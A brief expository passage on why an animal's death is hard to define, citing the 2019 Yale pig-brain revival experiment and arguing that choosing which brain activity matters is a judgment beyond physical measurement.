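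It is harder to say when an animal is dead, because its parts can die at different times. In 2019 Nenad Sestan's group at Yale pumped a blood substitute through the brains of pigs that had been dead for four hours. Many cells resumed their metabolism, but the coordinated electrical activity of a working brain did not return. Physical measurements established both facts. But to decide whether such a brain is dead, we have to choose which of these activities matters, and a biologist who knew no physics would face the same choice.
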